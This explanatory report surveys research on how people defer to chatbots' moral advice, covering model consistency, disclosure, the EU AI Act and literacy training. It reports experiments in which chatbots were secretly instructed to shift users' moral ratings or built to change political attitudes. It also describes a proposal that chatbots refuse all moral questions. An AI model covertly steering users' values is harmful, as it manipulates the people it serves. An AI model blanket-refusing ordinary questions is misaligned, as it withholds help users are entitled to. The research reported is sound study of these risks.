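A British study has since tested a wider range of reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) argue that few people ever face a trolley dilemma, so they chose everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300. After chatting live with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, 663 participants read its recommendation to take the higher price. The recommendation came with sensible reasons,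 a neutral summary of the situation instead of reasons, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated.

As in the trolley study, advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons. On a 100-point scale, advice without reasons moved answers 6.94 points towards selling at the higher price, while advice with absurd reasons moved them 6.93 points the other way. People evidently read the advice and checked it for signs of nonsense, which one would not expect if they merely wanted to escape the dilemma. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. In an earlier experiment, they had 490 participants talk to a chatbot that gave either useful advice or nonsense about potted plants and interpretive dance. Participants rated the nonsensical chatbot far lower, but its later, sensible advice on the dilemma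 influenced them just as much.

In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral thesis with four studies, Wolff (2026) likewise found advice from AI and from people equally persuasive, and attributes this to people following either as a shortcut to save effort. This explanation fits the 2026 results at least as well as the idea that people follow advice to escape a dilemma, and it also covers choices that nobody finds agonising. However, the shifts in the laptop experiment were much smaller than those in the trolley studies, so the trolley figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in daily life.

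### How consistent newer models are

The December 2022 version of ChatGPT has since been replaced, and Krügel and colleagues note in the follow-up preprint that later versions recognise the trolley problem and take no side. But users can still get a verdict if they insist on one. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), which Ostermaier did not co-author, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked two OpenAI models for a yes or no 1,000 times per dilemma. GPT-4o favoured the switch in 41.5 per cent of its answers, opposed it in 30.7 per cent and never favoured the push. o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, favoured the switch in 99.2 per cent of its answers and the push in 40.1 per cent. Pfeffer and colleagues took this as a sign that more capable models become more utilitarian.

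In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models, using the original question and variations of it. The variations reversed the order of "yes" and "no", described the dilemma instead of naming it, or asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of "Should I?".

| Model | Switch: answers in favour, lowest to highest across wordings | Bridge: answers in favour, lowest to highest across wordings |
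|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14–100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88–100% | 0–92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 2–71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86–97% | 5–43% |

GPT-4o's figure for the switch is low largely because the model refused to answer or answered evasively. When Himmelreich described the case or asked about permissibility, all four models favoured the switch in at least 94 per cent of answers. In the bridge case, the answers of every model except GPT-4o remained unstable. With the same wording and model version, GPT-4o's share of answers in favour of the switch fell from 30 to 14 per cent within nine days in March 2026. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software it runs around the model.

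More recent models are more consistent when only the wording changes. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models available in April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and each model gave the same verdict on nine or ten of these pairs. Ten pairs are too few to measure consistency precisely, but random advice would have produced many more contradictions. In 21 of the 100 scenarios, however, at least one model gave a different verdict from the rest, so the advice a user gets can depend on which company's chatbot they ask.

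The advice can also depend on who tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) covers 129,156 judgments by four somewhat older models on everyday conflicts. Superficial rewording changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is within the range of variation when the models were given identical questions. Telling the same story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral argument. In ambiguous cases, this cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But when conflicts were told from both sides, the trained model agreed with each narrator in 44 per cent of them, hardly less than before.

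A model's verdicts may even be steady because of a failure to account for changes in the scenario. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to rate someone who closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in, and then replaced the neighbour with an elderly mosquito. People no longer minded, but GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the act almost as harshly as before.

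### Whether chatbots still sway users

Recent experiments suggest that chatbots still influence moral judgment, and some of these experiments include the comparison group that the 2023 study lacked. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot programmed with either rule-based or utilitarian principles, and a control group did not. Compared with the control group, the utilitarian chatbot raised people's utilitarian leanings by 0.67 standard deviations and the rule-based one lowered them by 0.75. These effects are substantial and concern general leanings as well as the answer to one dilemma.

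People also change moral judgments they have already made. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgment of the switch case after reading a chatbot's counterargument, and 37 per cent reversed their judgment of the bridge case. The bridge result is closer to the American findings of 2023 than to Ikeda's. The study did not include human counterarguments for comparison, so it does not show that the chatbot itself was responsible for the reversals.

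The influence may last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate examples of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative, on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to make lenient people stricter and strict people more lenient. Average ratings among the lenient rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and were 4.67 two weeks later. Among the strict, they fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and then to 6.97. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which would produce the same pattern. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule this out, but the control scenarios had average ratings near the middle, so they are a weak check for this effect.

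In these three experiments, researchers chose which side the chatbots argued for, whereas an ordinary chatbot's advice reflects the model's own tendencies. In 2023 the worry was that ChatGPT's advice was arbitrary. If newer models mostly give the same answer, as Himmelreich found for the switch case, they could push many users in the same direction. Himmelreich thinks this uniform default may be more worrying than a gradual shift towards utilitarian advice, because it does not change with the details of a case and reaches people who are inclined to defer to it.

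## His public recommendations on transparency, oversight and literacy

In the interview with Jørgensen of 31 May 2023, Ostermaier concluded that telling people their moral advice comes from a chatbot is not enough if they follow it anyway. The interview also includes his most practical advice for users. His other recommendations come from papers and slides he wrote with Krügel and Uhl.

### The Danish interview

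Ostermaier describes ChatGPT as a "stochastic parrot", a critics' term for a program that strings words together without understanding them. Because ChatGPT cannot take responsibility, users have to make their own decisions and accept full moral responsibility for them. He suspects that people are most open to its influence when they are unsure what to do. That worries him because its advice is so arbitrary that they might as well toss a coin.

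Regulation can require a chatbot to identify itself, give balanced answers and leave certain questions unanswered. Ostermaier accepts all this but thinks nobody can make a chatbot perfectly safe, or at least not without ending up with "a very boring and useless chatbot". He therefore thinks users need training, starting at school. He suggests that users who have been given the arguments for something by ChatGPT also ask it for the arguments against, check with another bot, search for themselves to verify the information, and maybe talk to other people. He is confident that people can learn this, and compares AI to food, because people who want to lose weight control what and how much they eat rather than destroying their food.

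His own research points to a difficulty with this recommendation. Most participants in the 2023 ChatGPT study did not think the chatbot's advice had swayed them, and people who feel no influence have little reason to seek a second opinion. Teaching the checks at school might help, because people could then make them out of habit, even when they do not notice the influence.

Checking a chatbot's advice with a second chatbot has also become less useful. In 2023, a second answer could easily have shown that the first was arbitrary. The newer models that Madur tested mostly agree with one another, so a second chatbot will often repeat the first one's advice, and a user may mistake that for independent confirmation. Asking for the opposing arguments is a better check, since a model can usually argue for a position it would not recommend.

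### The joint argument for literacy

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl recommend literacy mainly because they found transparency and human oversight insufficient. They want bots to identify themselves, but in their experiments disclosure did not detectably reduce the influence of advice, and people followed even an algorithm that copied criminals. Oversight did not reliably help either, since players in the power-to-take game could have corrected a greedy algorithm but profited from it instead.

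On 21 September 2023 the three presented these findings at a seminar of the European Commission's Competence Centre on Behavioural Insights. In their slides, they called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea", because it makes people feel better about AI while the AI mostly makes the decision. They concluded that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and that regulation can help but responsible use ultimately requires digital literacy. They also proposed using ethical guidelines to define ethical AI and behavioural research to help find out how to achieve it.

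The placebo slogan overstates their findings. In the 2021 advice experiments, most participants sided with the stranger whatever the algorithm advised. The advice changed a minority of decisions, which is still serious if an employer or a court relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes.

A third option is for chatbots to refuse. In the 2023 ChatGPT paper, Krügel and colleagues argue that chatbots should not give moral advice, because they are not moral agents. They say developers should design chatbots to decline when an answer requires a moral stance or, ideally, to present arguments on both sides with a caveat. Training a chatbot to recognise the trolley problem is easy, but everyday dilemmas are varied and subtle. For example, someone who asks for help with an email cancelling a sale may not mention that they had promised the item to the buyer. The chatbot may then miss the moral question,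 and a naive user would not realise. Users can also find ways around a chatbot's rules.

Krügel and colleagues call better digital literacy among users the best remedy they can think of, and leave how to improve it to future research. They reach this recommendation by elimination, which shows only that the other measures fall short. Training users could fall short as well, and the three researchers have proposed it without testing it.

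By 2025, Ostermaier and his colleagues no longer thought digital literacy was enough. In the preprint *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, they concluded that users need ethical literacy too. If people follow advice to escape a dilemma, whether or not it comes with reasons, learning how a chatbot works will not stop them. They also need convictions of their own to reason from. *Justification optional*, the published version, concludes more tentatively that it "may take" ethical as well as digital literacy to protect users.

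The preprint also warns of the "manipulative power" of developers. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse moral questions, or to answer them in a particular way, decides what many people will read when they are unsure what is right. If these people follow advice without needing reasons, the company does not have to persuade them. Refusal therefore lets the developer decide which questions count as moral, whereas literacy would give users some of that control.

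Ostermaier's later public statements on AI appear to consist of these joint publications. The interview, the seminar slides and the ChatGPT papers deal with an ordinary kind of loss of control, in which a system meant to support a decision ends up making it. He does not appear to have published anything on humans losing control of advanced AI systems or on the risk of extinction.

### Other evidence on disclosure

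Leib, Köbis and colleagues also found that disclosure failed in an experiment with real money. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) is a preprint of their study, which *The Economic Journal* published in 2024. They gave 1,817 people a dice task like the one Ostermaier and Uhl had used. Each report was worth £0.50 to £3, and one participant in ten received the money. Before reporting, most participants read a text encouraging either honesty or dishonesty, written by another person or by GPT-J, an open-source language model that the researchers had trained on such texts. Some participants were told which had written it, while others were told only that either was equally likely.

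People who received no advice reported 3.98 on average, already above the 3.5 expected from honest reporting. AI advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 among those who did not know the source and to 4.61 among those who did. Human advice to lie raised it to 4.58 when the source was hidden. Based on the 95 per cent confidence interval, disclosing the source reduced the average by at most 0.24 points, about two fifths of the increase caused by AI advice. This is firmer evidence than that from the 2023 trolley study, whose results were compatible with a larger effect of disclosure.

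Leib and colleagues also told these participants how the algorithm worked, including that it produces text by predicting the next word, and they still followed its advice to lie. This partly answers the objection that subjects in the ChatGPT study may have known too little about the chatbot for disclosure to work. It also gives some reason to doubt that digital literacy is enough to protect people from such advice.

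Advice to be honest had no effect; participants who got it from the AI reported 4.00 on average. This could be a problem for Ostermaier's suggestion to ask for the other side, because people who stand to gain from a lie may hear both sides and act on the convenient one. The experiment did not test this, since each participant read only one text.

A study from the Wharton School did find that disclosure matters. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took twenty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them in his style. They then assigned 642 people at random to three groups:

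| What participants saw | What they chose | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to ask a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

In July 2026 *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, published on the university's news site, Penn Today, presented the study as evidence that attitudes change once people see how good AI guidance can be. The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is weak evidence for that, because the question changed along with the information. A person can find an AI's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their comparison of the last two groups avoids it and shows that naming the sources lowered the AI's share by about 7 percentage points.

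This does not contradict Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, since people can think less of advice and still follow it. Meincke and colleagues fear that early disclosure could keep people from using good advice, and cautiously suggest letting them engage with the arguments before they learn the source, whereas Ostermaier and his co-authors think disclosure does too little. Their recommendations for users are more similar. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that people could ask an AI how a liberal, a conservative or the pope would see their dilemma, much as Ostermaier advises asking for the cons.

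### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure and human oversight, the two safeguards that the Commission's guests called insufficient in 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates. Most of the rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the Council and the Parliament postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

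According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the delay postponed the human oversight duties for Annex III systems without changing their content. It did not affect the duty under Article 50 to tell people they are dealing with an AI. As of December 2026, the disclosure duty therefore applies, but the oversight duties for these systems will not apply for another year.

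Someone who asks a general chatbot whether to break a promise will benefit only from the transparency rule. Article 50 does not require the chatbot to give balanced answers or to decline to answer, the two further requirements that Ostermaier mentioned in the interview. A recruiter or prosecutor using a high-risk system will eventually be covered by the oversight rule too, but will then be in the same position as the players who let the greedy algorithm's demand stand.

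The legislators anticipated part of the problem, and Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Medical research suggests that this is difficult. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which help from a systematically biased AI cut the share of correct diagnoses by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations in the form of images made no significant difference to this harm. According to other work cited in the review, overseers need not only to be present but also to have sufficient knowledge, room to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. The Act could still achieve something if employers provide these, so the experiments are an argument against nominal oversight more than against oversight itself.

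### Whether literacy training works

Trials of AI literacy training have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), high school seniors solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. Students adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this share, but it did lead students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

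A longer and more practical course did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with guidance on asking questions and evaluating answers. Two days later, these pupils and an untrained control group, 116 pupils in total, used a chatbot for six science tasks. The trained pupils rephrased their questions and asked follow-up questions more often, and they judged more accurately whether the answers were correct. These skills are close to what Ostermaier wants schools to teach. The practical guidance may explain why the workshop worked when the text had not, but the two studies also differed in the participants' ages, the tasks and the measures.

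Both used questions with correct answers, which moral dilemmas often lack. Political persuasion is a closer parallel. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked to a language model that tried to change their attitudes or beliefs, and some saw a general warning first. As the title indicates, the warning helped. This is encouraging for Ostermaier's proposal. It suggests that people can use information about a chatbot if it alerts them to the risk of persuasion, which the disclosure in the trolley study did not do. But the warning came just before the conversation, so the result doesn't show that education would still work years later.

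Surveys are less informative, because people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a 2026 study, people with higher AI literacy checked the AI's output more and suspended their own judgment less. Once the analysis accounted for this vigilance, literacy had no significant direct link with harmful overreliance. That does little to undermine the case for training, which would be expected to work by making people more vigilant. In *Addicted to AI?*, a survey of trainee teachers, those who considered themselves more AI-literate trusted AI more, and impulsivity was the strongest driver of dependency. The paper recommends teaching literacy together with self-regulation, such as the habit of stopping to think before handing a task to AI.

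None of these trials taught people to reason about moral questions, so they did not test the ethical half of the remedy. The best available hint comes from a radiology experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, but only from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Knowing the subject gave some protection, roughly as Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl hope ethical literacy will. Yet even the very experienced radiologists, who had years of training and a correct answer to find, got more than half of these cases wrong.
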